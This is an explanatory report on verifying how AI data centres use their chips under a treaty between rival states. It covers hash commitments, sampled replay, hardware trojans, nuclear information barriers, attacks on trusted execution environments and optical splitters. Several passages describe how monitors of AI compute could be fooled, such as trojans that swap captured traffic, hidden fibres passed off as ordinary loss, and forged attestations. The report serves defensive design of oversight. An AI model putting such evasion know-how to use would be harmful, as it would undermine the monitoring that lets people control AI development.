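# Verifying compute use without mutually trusted hardware

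## The problem of a processor that only one side trusts

Compute verification means checking how the owner of a data centre has used its processors. "Compute" is the AI industry's word for processing power. Governments that want rules on advanced AI have reason to start with compute. Training a leading model, or serving it to millions of people, takes thousands of specialised chips for months, and inspectors can visit the buildings that hold them. Data and algorithms leave far less to examine. Most designs for compute verification date from 2025 and 2026, and most exist on paper or in simulation.

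Suppose two rival states agree that certain data centres may only serve approved AI models to users. Nobody may train a new model there, run an unapproved one, or use an approved one for a forbidden purpose such as fraud. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes the terms "Prover" and "Verifier" from computer security. The Prover owns and runs the hardware, and wants to show that it complies without giving up its secrets. The Verifier demands evidence of compliance. Under a treaty, each state would normally be the Prover for its own data centres and the Verifier for the other's.

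Inspectors who visit a data center can count the chips and still not know what the chips are computing. They could find out from the data moving through the machines, but those are the data the Prover most wants to protect: customers' conversations, program code, and the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

### Two demands on one device

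The Verifier asks to put a recording device on the data centre's cables. The Verifier needs a record that the Prover cannot forge, while the Prover needs assurance that the device sends out only what the two have agreed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) includes both demands in its design requirements: the Prover must be unable to hide significant amounts of information in the monitored traffic, and the Verifier must be unable to extract the Prover's proprietary information.

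If the Prover builds the device, its engineers design the chip and keep the device in their building, so the Verifier cannot tell whether the records it receives match the traffic. The device could leave a secret training run out of the records, or replace those hours with plausible chatbot requests. If the Verifier builds the device, it can trust the records, but the device reads everything that crosses the Prover's cables. A hidden function in the chip could then leak secrets by slightly shifting when it sends each message, or by modulating its laser in a way that ordinary receivers ignore. The Prover cannot rule this out by looking at the chip.

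Buying the device from a neutral supplier mostly shifts the problem to the supplier, since each side must then believe that the supplier has kept the other side's intelligence service out. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya thinks states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own governments.

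The obvious remedy is mutually trusted hardware, a processor that both Prover and Verifier believe does only what its specification lists, but this is very hard to make. A unilaterally trusted processor, which only one of the two parties trusts, is less demanding, and each state can hope to build its own.

### From traffic to verdict

Designers can ease the conflict by giving the Verifier a hash of the traffic instead of the traffic itself. A hash is a short string computed from data. It changes if the data change, and nobody can practically recover the data from it. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any input into 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". The input used to compute a hash is called its preimage.

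In March, say, the data centre answers a user's question, and a hash of the question and answer goes to the Verifier at once. That hash is a commitment. It fixes the data now so that the Prover can reveal them later and the Verifier can check them. In June the Verifier picks this hash out of millions and challenges the Prover to produce the preimage. If the Prover produces an altered conversation, the hash comes out different. If the Prover claims to have lost the record, the Prover has failed the check. Meanwhile the Verifier has held nothing since March but 64 meaningless characters. (A short or predictable preimage is a weak spot, because anyone can guess it and hash the guess. Practical commitment schemes mix in random bits for that reason.)

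Verification then has four stages:

1. Capture. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a data link for monitoring, takes in what enters and leaves the machines.
2. Commitment. Hashes of that traffic go to the Verifier, and the Prover stores the preimages.
3. Replay. For a random sample of hashes, the Prover brings the preimages into an auditing environment, an isolated room of computers, where machines run the declared computation again to see whether it gives the recorded output.
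4. Judgement. Software in the same room examines whether the agreement allowed the work, and only an agreed verdict leaves.

Cankaya's principle is to capture everything and open only samples later. The delay saves effort and also helps deter cheating. Inspectors can return to old records with newer software, so a cheater has to anticipate what they will look for in the future.

Hashing alone does not meet the two demands, because some processor has to compute the hashes from the plaintext data. The Prover could use its own chip to commit to false data, but a chip controlled by the Verifier would have access to the Prover's secrets. A design also has to deal with this problem in the auditing environment, where machines open the sampled records and run them.

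### An opponent who must not be caught

Cankaya assumes the worst about both parties. The Prover and the Verifier may each be a government acting with all its domestic companies and have the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world. The Prover wants to break the rules without being detected. The hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, and a system that can catch this by replaying the work can also catch an unapproved model or a covert training run. The Verifier wants to steal the weights, code and training data. Each party therefore distrusts any chip that it did not fabricate and assemble at home, even after inspecting it.

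Against opponents like these it seems that only perfect security would do, with not one secret computation physically possible. Cankaya rejects that standard and adopts a model from cryptography, which Aumann and Lindell set out in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. A covert adversary is a party willing to cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Write *p* for the chance of detection, *C* for what exposure would cost the cheater and *G* for what the cheater stands to gain. Cheating does not pay when

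*p* × *C* > *G*.

If a state values a secret training run at 10 and would lose 100 by exposure, any detection chance above 10 per cent deters it. Unlike an openly hostile attacker, who can fail repeatedly and try again, a party that has to stay inside the treaty cannot risk one visible failure. The defender can keep adding imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worthwhile.

Random sampling fits this model well. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, and the Verifier challenges *k* records at random, the chance of hitting at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, one record in a thousand is false, and 3,200 challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. That chance is the same whether the data centre produced a million records or a trillion. The calculation assumes that replay will expose any false record the Verifier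 opens.

If a government believes that a secret AI project would bring a decisive and lasting advantage, *G* may exceed any penalty the other side could impose, and then no value of *p* is high enough to deter it. Cankaya raises two further difficulties. First, a state can rehearse an attack on a replica of the monitoring system and use only what has worked reliably, which lowers *p*, although the attack must still defeat every layer at once, every time. Second, a mismatched hash can result from either cheating or a fault, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. A cheater who can plausibly blame a malfunction faces a smaller *C*, while a Verifier who treats each glitch as a violation will soon wreck the treaty. Cankaya proposes testing the system until both sides know its ordinary faults, and agreeing beforehand on steps of deeper disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice.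 Those steps have not yet been worked out.

### How the earlier reports relied on shared trust

The main surveys of AI verification from 2024 and 2025 all encountered the two demands, and each assigned part of the work to machines that both sides could trust.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also written at MIRI, considered how a state might show that its known chips were not carrying out a large training run. One method has the Verifier re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak it. They called such infrastructure "a tall order" and said its development must begin early. Another method places a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They thought one version of this could be designed and tested in under two years,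 but said the vast majority of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years of research first.

They also described a cruder check that does not require inspecting the data. It restricts the bandwidth between groups of chips so severely that the groups can serve text to users but cannot efficiently join in a large training run. That may be enough to enforce a rule against large training runs. It would not enforce the agreement between the two rival states above, because a low-bandwidth link can carry an unapproved model's output as easily as an approved one's.

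Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, described six layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the AI chips, two on devices outside them, and three on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. For the outside devices to be "mutually vetted", both parties would use the same simple, open-source designs, watch over their manufacture, scan the devices and take a random sample apart. For analysing sensitive records, the report proposes small trusted clusters. In one version, which later designs take much further, the Verifier supplies and operates the computers so that it can trust the results, while the Prover controls the room and everything that leaves it, and so does not need to trust the computers. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but expected that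 a determined state could probably circumvent the chip-based and device-based layers until research made substantial progress. Only the layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the University of Oxford and many other institutions, relies most heavily on joint trust. They proposed two schemes. The first uses confidential computing, a feature of some current AI chips that runs an agreed program on private data and releases only the result. The second adds new hardware to the data centre's network to produce commitments to all traffic. Both schemes end in a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together, where computers open the committed data without either party seeing it. They judged that rules on data centre computation are unverifiable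 today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They suggested that the network hardware might take only months of focused work, but said that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of installing it at scale. They list a roadmap to the neutral data centre as research still to be done.

Confidential computing is the only one of these ingredients that people have tried. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the participants inspected code together and then ran it on data they kept private from one another. Harack considers confidential computing good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it for state secrets. Its engineers did not design it to withstand an attack by the United States or China.

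The 2026 proposals try to do without a jointly trusted processor. Cankaya and colleagues, in a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, specify a Secure Gateway Device, which taps and hashes traffic at the edge of a data centre. They reason that two machines with different owners can check each other if both receive the same signal, and that a piece of glass, which both parties can inspect, can split a beam of light between them. The Verifier's processor computes the hashes. The Prover sees exactly what the Verifier receives and recomputes the hashes to check that nothing else went out.

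That paper removes the shared processor only from capture and commitment. It leaves replay to a separate cluster that the Verifier trusts, and cites work on confidential computing facilities for the method. Cankaya's working paper extends the idea to the auditing environment, where each party would run its own machines on the same records and nothing would leave until their results matched. This design is more complete but less tested, and Cankaya presents it as a draft and invites specialists to find the mistakes. The gateway paper contains a specification, storage estimates and a guess that a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers a few months, but no measurements from a working device. Both designs still require both sides to trust the optical parts, and the guards and inspectors who make sure that no cable bypasses the tap. They therefore depend on people being able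 to check optical parts and physical access more easily than a chip, which seems likely, though nobody has yet tested this against a hostile state.

### The demand so far

Interest in this kind of verification has grown faster than any government's commitment to it. In August 2026, TIME's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers building the technology that a slowdown would need. In September, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither comes with any means of verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* By mid-November the incident channel was not yet working, although the two sides planned to discuss sharing their methods of testing advanced AI (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord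 ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Later that month, after a summit in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The most direct treatment is scholarly work, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which explores what the two countries could and could not verify together. It is also possible that the demand will never become pressing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow its own laboratories and probably keep its lead, in which case it would not necessarily need an agreement with China.

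### What a perfect monitor would still miss

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four claims that a Verifier has to check: (1) the declared work is what the Prover says it is, (2) the declared work obeys the rules, (3) the known data centres do no undeclared work, and (4) no hidden data centres exist. Tapping the cables and replaying samples helps check claims 1 and 3, and provides the data for checking claim 2.

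Monitoring declared data centres does nothing about hidden ones, which Cankaya and colleagues exclude from their scope. This gap matters because a cheater will choose the route least likely to be detected, so the whole regime's chance of detecting cheating is roughly that of its weakest part. Excellent monitors in every declared building would give a cheating state a reason to build an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret sites, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many smaller locations.

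Writing the rules is also a separate problem. Software in the auditing environment can apply a rule such as "this model may not answer requests of that kind", but somebody has to decide that the rule is the right one and state it precisely enough for a machine. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cap on the number of operations used in training. An inspector may be able to verify that number exactly, but the cap may still fail to prevent the harmful capability that worried the governments.

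## Why a jointly trusted chip is hard to build

If Prover and Verifier both trusted the same chip, most low-trust verification measures would be unnecessary. The chip could sit on the data centre's cable, hash the traffic and send out only the hashes, and neither party would need a second device to monitor it. Nuclear inspectors have wanted a similar device since about 1990. Engineers have built several prototypes, but rival states do not accept any of them for measuring real warheads.

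### Openings for an attacker

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuit. It may leak a secret, weaken a cipher or give control of the chip to anyone who knows the trigger. Unlike a software flaw, it cannot be removed by an update.

Several companies handle a chip before it is used, which creates many chances to tamper with it. A design firm draws the circuit, often using blocks licensed from other firms, and sends the layout file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry uses the file to make masks, the stencils that shape each layer of silicon and metal. Another company seals the chip in its package, and a distributor delivers it. A licensed block can contain a backdoor, a hacker can edit the layout file on its way to the foundry, a foundry engineer can alter it after it arrives, and a courier can swap the finished chip for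 a copy. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of trojans (malicious changes to a chip's circuits) mainly in design and manufacturing.

Chips are also vulnerable during delivery. In 2010 prosecutors charged the chip broker VisionTech with selling fakes, many of them meant for train brakes, fighter-jet radar and missile control. Those chips were counterfeits, though, and as late as 2014 researchers knew of no reported hardware trojans outside laboratories.

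A state can reduce these risks by making its chips at home, but spies can recruit staff at a domestic foundry too, as an expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* points out. Domestic production also helps only one party, since being made in America does not make a chip more trustworthy to China.

### A trojan without an extra wire

The best-known laboratory trojan, described in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), alters a chip's transistors without changing any wiring. A transistor is a tiny switch in silicon. To make it work, the foundry dopes the silicon, adding traces of other elements that give some patches mobile positive charges and others mobile negative ones. The trojan swaps the two types of dopant in a few places.

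The simplest example was an inverter, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. One transistor connects its output to the supply voltage (1), and another connects it to ground (0). Using the wrong dopant in these transistors permanently connected the output to the supply and disconnected it from ground. The gate then always output 1, although every wire and outline in the layout was unchanged.

They then applied the method to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. This generator produces random numbers by encrypting a changing 128-bit state under a 128-bit secret key. The team fixed the whole key and all but 32 bits of the state at constants they chose. To an outsider, each number still appears to have 2^128 possible values, but anyone who knows the constants has to try only 2^32, about four billion, which an ordinary computer can do. In a verification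 device, this sabotage would let a Verifier predict the random bits that protect short records from guessing.

The altered generator passed NIST's statistical tests for randomness, because good encryption makes even poor inputs look random. It could also pass the processor's built-in self-test, which feeds the generator a known input at every start and compares a 32-bit checksum of the output with a stored value. An attacker can search in simulation for constants that give the right checksum, which takes about two billion attempts on average. In a second design, the team changed two gates in an encryption circuit so that their power consumption revealed the key, without changing the circuit's logic.

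Becker and colleagues also expected photographs of an opened chip not to show the change, since they usually show wires and outlines but not dopants. They did not test this, because they worked in layout software and simulation and had no manufactured trojan to photograph.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, tested detection on a real chip that used the same principle as dopant trojans to hide its design from copyists. They stripped the chip down to the layer where the metal contacts touch the silicon, then used an electron microscope to distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon. Given this result, Cankaya's description of dopant trojans as nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy is too strong. The method is expensive, however, because that layer can need up to 16 times as many images as a metal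 layer.

### Look-alike cells

Designers build most digital chips from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a small logical operation. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could swap one cell for another without leaving a visible trace. They used public electron microscope images, taken from the back, of four real chips with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres.

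In all four libraries, the team found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same or nearly the same. Most were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and a cell that inverts it. The resemblance remained after the team averaged many images of each cell to remove noise, so they concluded that it comes largely from the libraries and not from poor photographs. The 28-nanometre library was markedly worse than the others. To show what an attacker could do with such a pair, the team designed a backdoor that gives a program on a small open-source processor privileges it should not have.

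One person with access to the layout files could carry out this attack, and an honest foundry would then manufacture the altered chip by its normal procedure. But Dorschel and colleagues claim only that the cells look identical in this set of images. Imaging that reveals dopants might distinguish some pairs, though they expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip. They also found that software can identify the look-alike pairs in advance, so designers of sensitive chips can leave those cells out with little effect on area or speed.

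Each of the usual inspection methods leaves some kind of trojan undetected:

| Method | What it checks | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Whether the design obeys its specification, by mathematical proof | Anything that someone changes after the design is finished |
| Functional testing | The finished chip's answers to chosen inputs | A trojan that waits for an input nobody tries |
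| Built-in self-test | Faults, at every start | A trojan that fits the test, or sits inside the test circuit |
| Comparison of power use or timing | Differences from a chip known to be clean | Very small trojans, below roughly a ten-thousandth of the circuit |
| Electron microscopy | Shapes on an opened chip against the layout | Look-alike cells, and any chip that the inspector did not open |
| X-ray imaging | The inside of an intact chip | Fine detail, unless the inspector has a particle accelerator as the X-ray source |

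Comparing a chip with a clean one is also circular, because someone must first establish that the reference chip is clean. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the University of Oxford, examines countermeasures from design to manufacture and concludes that no single one gives enough protection. It recommends layering different checks and using the most demanding ones on the chips whose subversion would do most harm. Neutral third parties would carry out verification, and manufacturers would share data in ways that protect their trade secrets.

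### The receiver in front of the hash

A chip that only computes hashes seems simple enough to check by such means, but a fibre tap also needs hardware to convert the light it receives into bits before any chip can hash them.

Reading bits from light is easy on a slow link, where a bright pulse means 1 and a dark interval means 0. Fast links often use four levels of brightness, so each pulse carries two bits, and they send tens of billions of pulses a second. The pulses blur together on the way. The receiver has to measure the voltage from its light sensor, correct for the blur, find where each pulse begins, identify which of the four levels it had, and use extra bits from the sender to repair the remaining errors. A digital signal processor, itself a sophisticated chip, does this work.

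Even a perfect hashing chip hashes whatever data the receiver's processor sends it. A trojan in the receiver could recognise a secret pattern in the traffic and replace the data that follows with something harmless. Cankaya estimates that securing such a processor's supply chain takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one state has to trust it. For a jointly trusted tap, the same work would have to satisfy two states.

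### Thirty years of nuclear prototypes

Nuclear arms control has the longest record of attempts to build electronics that two rivals trust. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead before the host dismantles it. Measuring the object's radiation could confirm this, but it would also reveal the warhead's design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have therefore worked on information barriers, which are systems that measure the radiation, keep the data secret, and display only "pass" or "fail".

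*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews the main systems and the trust that each party had to place in them. The host, who is in the Prover's position, needs certification, which establishes that the device will not leak the measurement even when it malfunctions. The inspector, who is in the Verifier's position, needs authentication, which establishes that the verdict comes from the real measurement and that the host has no hidden switch to change it.

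Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began developing one of the earliest barriers, CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology), in the late 1980s. A germanium detector measured the energies of the gamma rays from the object, and a computer with an Intel 186 processor checked them against attributes the parties had agreed on beforehand, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The designers wrote their own software and used no general-purpose operating system, so there was less code to inspect. Both parties still had to trust the processor and the commercial hardware that turned the detector's signal into numbers.

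TRIS, the Trusted Radiation Inspection System from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, instead compared the object with a template, the recorded gamma spectrum of a warhead that both sides accepted as genuine. It used a simpler detector and took minutes, while attribute measurements could take hours. A tamper-proof enclosure held two computers, a "red" one on the secret side and a "black" one on the open side. In early versions, the commercial instrument that sorted gamma rays by energy sat outside the enclosure. Later versions put a custom-built replacement inside. The template created a new problem because it was itself secret. The inspector had to trust that it came from a real warhead and that nobody had altered it since, while the host had to trust the storage that kept it from the inspector.

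Later systems tended to be more complicated. One American design, for a joint initiative with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. A British–Norwegian project instead used a small 8-bit processor and published its designs. Kütt and Glaser concluded that there had never been a system that a host was willing to let measure classified objects and that also gave an inspector high confidence in the result.

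Verification under actual treaties was even more limited. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed inspectors only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. They checked the counters mostly by holding up a radioactive source to see whether the count rose. This functional test would miss a dormant trojan.

### Taking a random sample apart

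To be highly confident in a measurement, the inspector might need to examine the equipment afterward. But by then the equipment has handled the host's secrets, so the host will not let it leave. Random selection can avoid this conflict. One party supplies a batch of identical devices, and the other randomly chooses some to use and others, which have never handled any secrets, to take home and dismantle.

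Suppose a supplier brings ten devices, and the other party installs one and dismantles four. If the supplier has tampered with two of the ten, the chance that a tampered device goes into service while the four dismantled ones are all clean is 1 in 9. Tampering with fewer or more than two lowers this chance. The chance that the four dismantled devices include at least one tampered device is 2 in 3, so the odds are poor for a covert adversary.

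The arithmetic assumes that the laboratory can recognise a tampered device when it examines one. Random selection works well against a few swapped or doctored units. When a trojan is in the masks, every unit contains it, and a larger sample adds little if the microscope cannot distinguish the trojan from the intended circuit. This is why the look-alike cells are dangerous. Members of a forum run by Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, have tried to turn destructive inspection into a formal protocol. According to *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, they chose destructive techniques because these seemed the most potent and the hardest to build a protocol around.

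### Chips too old to have been sabotaged

Kütt and Glaser proposed using a processor whose makers could not have known what it would later measure. They built an information barrier based on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one. Enthusiasts have photographed it, drawn its complete circuit and built working replicas from individual transistors. A saboteur in the 1970s would have had to plant a flaw that could defeat an inspection system nobody had yet designed and stay hidden from these enthusiasts for over forty years.

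The old machine was good enough for the job. It recorded 262,144 gamma rays, sorted them into twelve energy bins, and compared each bin's measured count *M* with the template's count *T* by summing (*M* − *T*)² / *T* over the bins. A large total means the objects differ. In tests with mock-ups and ordinary laboratory sources, the system detected subtle differences in two to three minutes.

This argument makes a backdoor implausible but does not prove that none exists. The prototype also needed a newer circuit board to turn the detector's pulses into numbers. Because the 6502 is still made today, a suspicious inspector would also want to know that the one in the socket was old.

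The same trick does not work for monitoring an AI data centre. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* (Cankaya) estimates that a site with 100,000 AI chips serving text would have 400 gigabits of traffic a second. The 6502 in the Apple IIe runs at about one million cycles a second. Even if it could hash one byte per cycle, which it cannot, the site would need 50,000 of them.

Other researchers tried to keep electronics out of the secret measurement. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, passed neutrons through objects into detectors made of tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when a neutron hits them. They could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing the shape or composition of either. This works because the inspector is checking a physical object. A data centre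 monitor has to hash network traffic, which requires digital computation, so it needs a processor, although simple optical parts can control what data enters and leaves the processor.

### Does anyone have an accepted method?

Cankaya sums up the nuclear experience by quoting a remark that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The working paper credits the remark to "one review", but its link seems to lead to a 2016 research paper, *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues. That paper proposes verifying warheads with a physical form of hashing that needs neither electronics nor software, so a pessimistic view of electronics would be part of its motivation.

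The remark still holds. Kütt and Glaser found no accepted barrier in 2019. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* reported that decades of work had not produced a fully formulated optimal protocol. Ilhan and colleagues' verdict on individual techniques dates from April 2026. Formal verification can prove that a small design matches its specification, but the proof does not cover the trojans described above, which are inserted after the design is finished.

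The remark is about proof, but a treaty may not need proof. Against a covert adversary, a Verifier needs only a high enough chance of exposing a trojan, and how high depends on how much the adversary would gain from it.

### Why a trusted execution environment does not settle it

Manufacturers of some commercial processors already claim that their chips protect a computation from the machine's owner. These chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs a program and encrypts its memory so the operating system cannot read it. Confidential computing, which Harack and colleagues would use for inspections, relies on this feature. The chip also issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. A remote party can check the signature and then, in principle, send the program secrets.

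The signature can be trusted only if the key behind it can. The manufacturer places a secret key in each chip, or certifies one, and vouches for it with a master key. Whoever controls the master key can vouch for a chip that does not exist, or for one that leaks secrets. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, the leading makers of such chips for data centres, are American companies. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that the US government had never compelled or infiltrated them, and an American inspector would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

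Physical access is the other weakness, because in an inspection the Prover keeps the machine in its own building. In 2025 several academic teams published attacks on Intel and AMD server processors that used a small circuit board between the processor and its memory to observe or tamper with the encrypted data. The processors always encrypted the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, which gave the attackers patterns to work from. In some cases they recovered the signing key and could then forge attestations for programs that had never run in the protected area. The equipment was cheap enough for a hobbyist. The manufacturers had excluded such attacks from the threats they promised to resist. That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own data centers, but under a treaty the data center's owner is the party under suspicion.

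Guards and cameras from both sides could make such attacks much harder but would do nothing about the master key. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* therefore divides the problem into two projects. One is to secure the finished chip against remote and physical attackers, and the other is to secure it against its own supply chain, on which there is less research.

### The case for trying anyway

A jointly trusted processor beside each AI chip could monitor the work directly and block a forbidden job before it starts. A tap captures only the traffic at the edge of a group of machines, so somebody has to infer what happened inside, and it can only help to expose a forbidden job later. With a trusted processor, both parties could also do without the duplicate machines and isolated rooms they use to recompute each other's results.

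FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is one such proposal. It adds a guarantee processor that checks the AI hardware's work against agreed rules and can block it. A shared enclosure around the processor and the AI hardware would show evidence of tampering. All parties could study the design, and they could change the rules later by agreeing on new software. The AI chip itself would not have to be fully trusted, because the guarantee processor would sit between the chip and outside systems.

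Supporters can also point out that the guarantee processor may be far smaller than the chip it guards and need not come from the most advanced factory. A laboratory can photograph a greater share of a circuit made on an older process with larger features. Research on trojans also helps the defender. Sugawara and colleagues made dopants visible, and Dorschel and colleagues can list the cells to avoid. Their image comparison found all the trojans that an earlier team had planted in the four chips, although those trojans did not use the look-alike pairs.

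Reconfigurable chips add a different protection. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) leaves the factory as a grid of general-purpose logic, and the buyer decides afterwards how to connect it. A saboteur at the foundry therefore cannot know which part of the grid will compute the hashes. The parties could even choose the arrangement at random after delivery, so that a trojan aimed at one spot would probably miss the hashing circuits. But some circuits stay fixed, including those that load the arrangement and those that carry data in and out, and a saboteur would target these. Hardened FPGAs are already used for air-defence communications, where only one state has to trust them.

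The two sides could also supervise the manufacture together, as Baker and colleagues suggest for simple monitoring devices. Each side would check the open design with its own software and confirm that the foundry had the agreed layout file. Engineers from both sides would watch the masks and wafers, and each side would take random chips home to dissect. A saboteur would have to deceive experts looking for sabotage during production, and a laboratory with better microscopes could still discover the sabotage later. Flashbots considers a verifiable supply chain "within reach" and cites existing and ongoing research on its parts.

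A handful of companies now make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a few agreements could put a guarantee processor into most new hardware. This would become harder if production spread to more countries. The research takes years, so it would have to start well before the result is needed for a treaty. Little of it would be wasted, because a state that wants to trust its own monitoring chips also has to secure their supply chain.

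### Cankaya's objection

Cankaya recommends that researchers "strongly" de-prioritise work on general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states would both trust. The alternative is to let each party bring its own processor, have the processors check one another, and limit joint inspection to simple optical parts.

The main obstacle is that new AI hardware takes years to develop, while Cankaya wants a system that governments could deploy within weeks or months of deciding to, using parts already on the market. A guarantee processor inside future chips would also not cover the many chips already in service. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Neither approach has a tested price, but supporters of a trusted chip could reply that its cost per unit falls once factories make millions,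 whereas guards, duplicate machines and isolated rooms have to be paid for at every site.

The two positions partly agree on small chips. Cankaya says that nuclear researchers failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal custom chips, so minimal ones may be feasible. The earlier essay on network taps grants that transparent design and supply chains might also establish mutual trust in some components, as an extra layer of defence. The disagreement over how much a small chip can do is harder to resolve. A chip that compares two strings of bits can be minimal, but a guarantee processor has to recognise a forbidden use of AI in whatever form it arrives, which takes a good deal of software and a processor capable of running it.

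Cankaya also assumes the most capable attacker in the world, one that can use a whole country's companies. Dorschel and colleagues study a much weaker attacker, and concede that no practical defence exists against an attacker with no restrictions. Cankaya's assumption is too severe for verification between companies, or between a government and firms under its own law, where a well-inspected chip or even a trusted execution environment may be good enough. It is hard to dismiss for verification between the United States and China. A jointly made chip would then have to rely on deterrence, which would work only while the saboteur stood to lose more from exposure than it would gain from the secrets.

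## Splitting light so that both sides see the same signal

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose relies on a passive optical splitter, a glass part without electronics that divides the light in one fibre between two or more fibres. The splitter gives the Prover an exact copy of the hashes that the Verifier's processor sends out. Network engineers already use splitters to tap fibres for troubleshooting and security analysis, as Siemon's *Optical Network Tapping* explains. Phone companies use far more of them. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* quotes a figure of about 200 million for China Mobile alone over 2025 to 2027.

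### Two ways to divide a beam

An optical fibre carries light in a thin glass core. The surrounding glass bends light slightly less, which keeps the beam inside, but a small part of the light wave always extends beyond the core's edge.

A fused biconical taper uses that overhang. The manufacturer lays two fibres side by side, heats them until they fuse, and pulls the joint into a thin neck. There the cores are too narrow to hold the light, so the wave in one core reaches into the other and light leaks across. If light of power *P* enters the first fibre, the two fibres leave the neck with

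*P*₁ = *P* cos²(*κL*) and *P*₂ = *P* sin²(*κL*),

where *L* is the length of the neck and *κ* measures how strongly the cores are coupled. The machine monitors both outputs during the pull and stops at the ratio the customer ordered. An even split needs *κL* = π/4, or about 0.79, and sending 10 per cent into the second fibre needs about 0.32. *κ* also depends on the wavelength of the light, which gives an attacker something to work with.

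A planar lightwave circuit does the same job on a small glass chip with no transistors. The manufacturer etches channels that guide light as a fibre core does. In the version Cankaya describes, the channel opens into a wider area where the light spreads into several overlapping patterns. These reinforce each other at certain points, and an output channel starts at each point. Other versions fork the channel.

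Each output of a splitter carries the same pulses as the input, only dimmer. Neither splitter has a memory, a power supply or a light source, so it cannot store a message, send one of its own, or recognise a secret bit pattern and respond to it, as a hardware trojan can.

All this is true of the glass, but a saboteur could hide a small circuit or a third fibre in the box around it. An inspector can start by measuring the power that goes in and comes out. But good fused splitters lose up to 0.2 dB (decibels) beyond the split itself, or about 4.5 per cent of the light, so a hidden fibre that took 1 per cent could pass as ordinary loss. The inspector therefore also has to look inside the box, which is much easier than inspecting a processor. The glass is transparent, and its light-carrying channels are several micrometres wide, hundreds of times wider than the smallest features of the chips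 that electron microscopes could not adequately inspect in the previous section. In case inspection destroys the part, Cankaya proposes making it hot-swappable, so that either side can demand any splitter at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

### What a split costs

Engineers measure light loss in decibels because the losses along a link can then be added together. If a fraction *f* of the light gets through, the loss is −10 log₁₀ *f* decibels, so the loss is about 3 dB when half the light gets through and 10 dB when a tenth does. The table compares ideal splits with the catalogue values for single-mode fibre in *MOD-TAP* (2017), a data sheet for commercial tap modules.

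| Split (main : tapped) | Ideal loss, main / tapped (dB) | *MOD-TAP* catalogue loss (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 3.6 / 3.6 |
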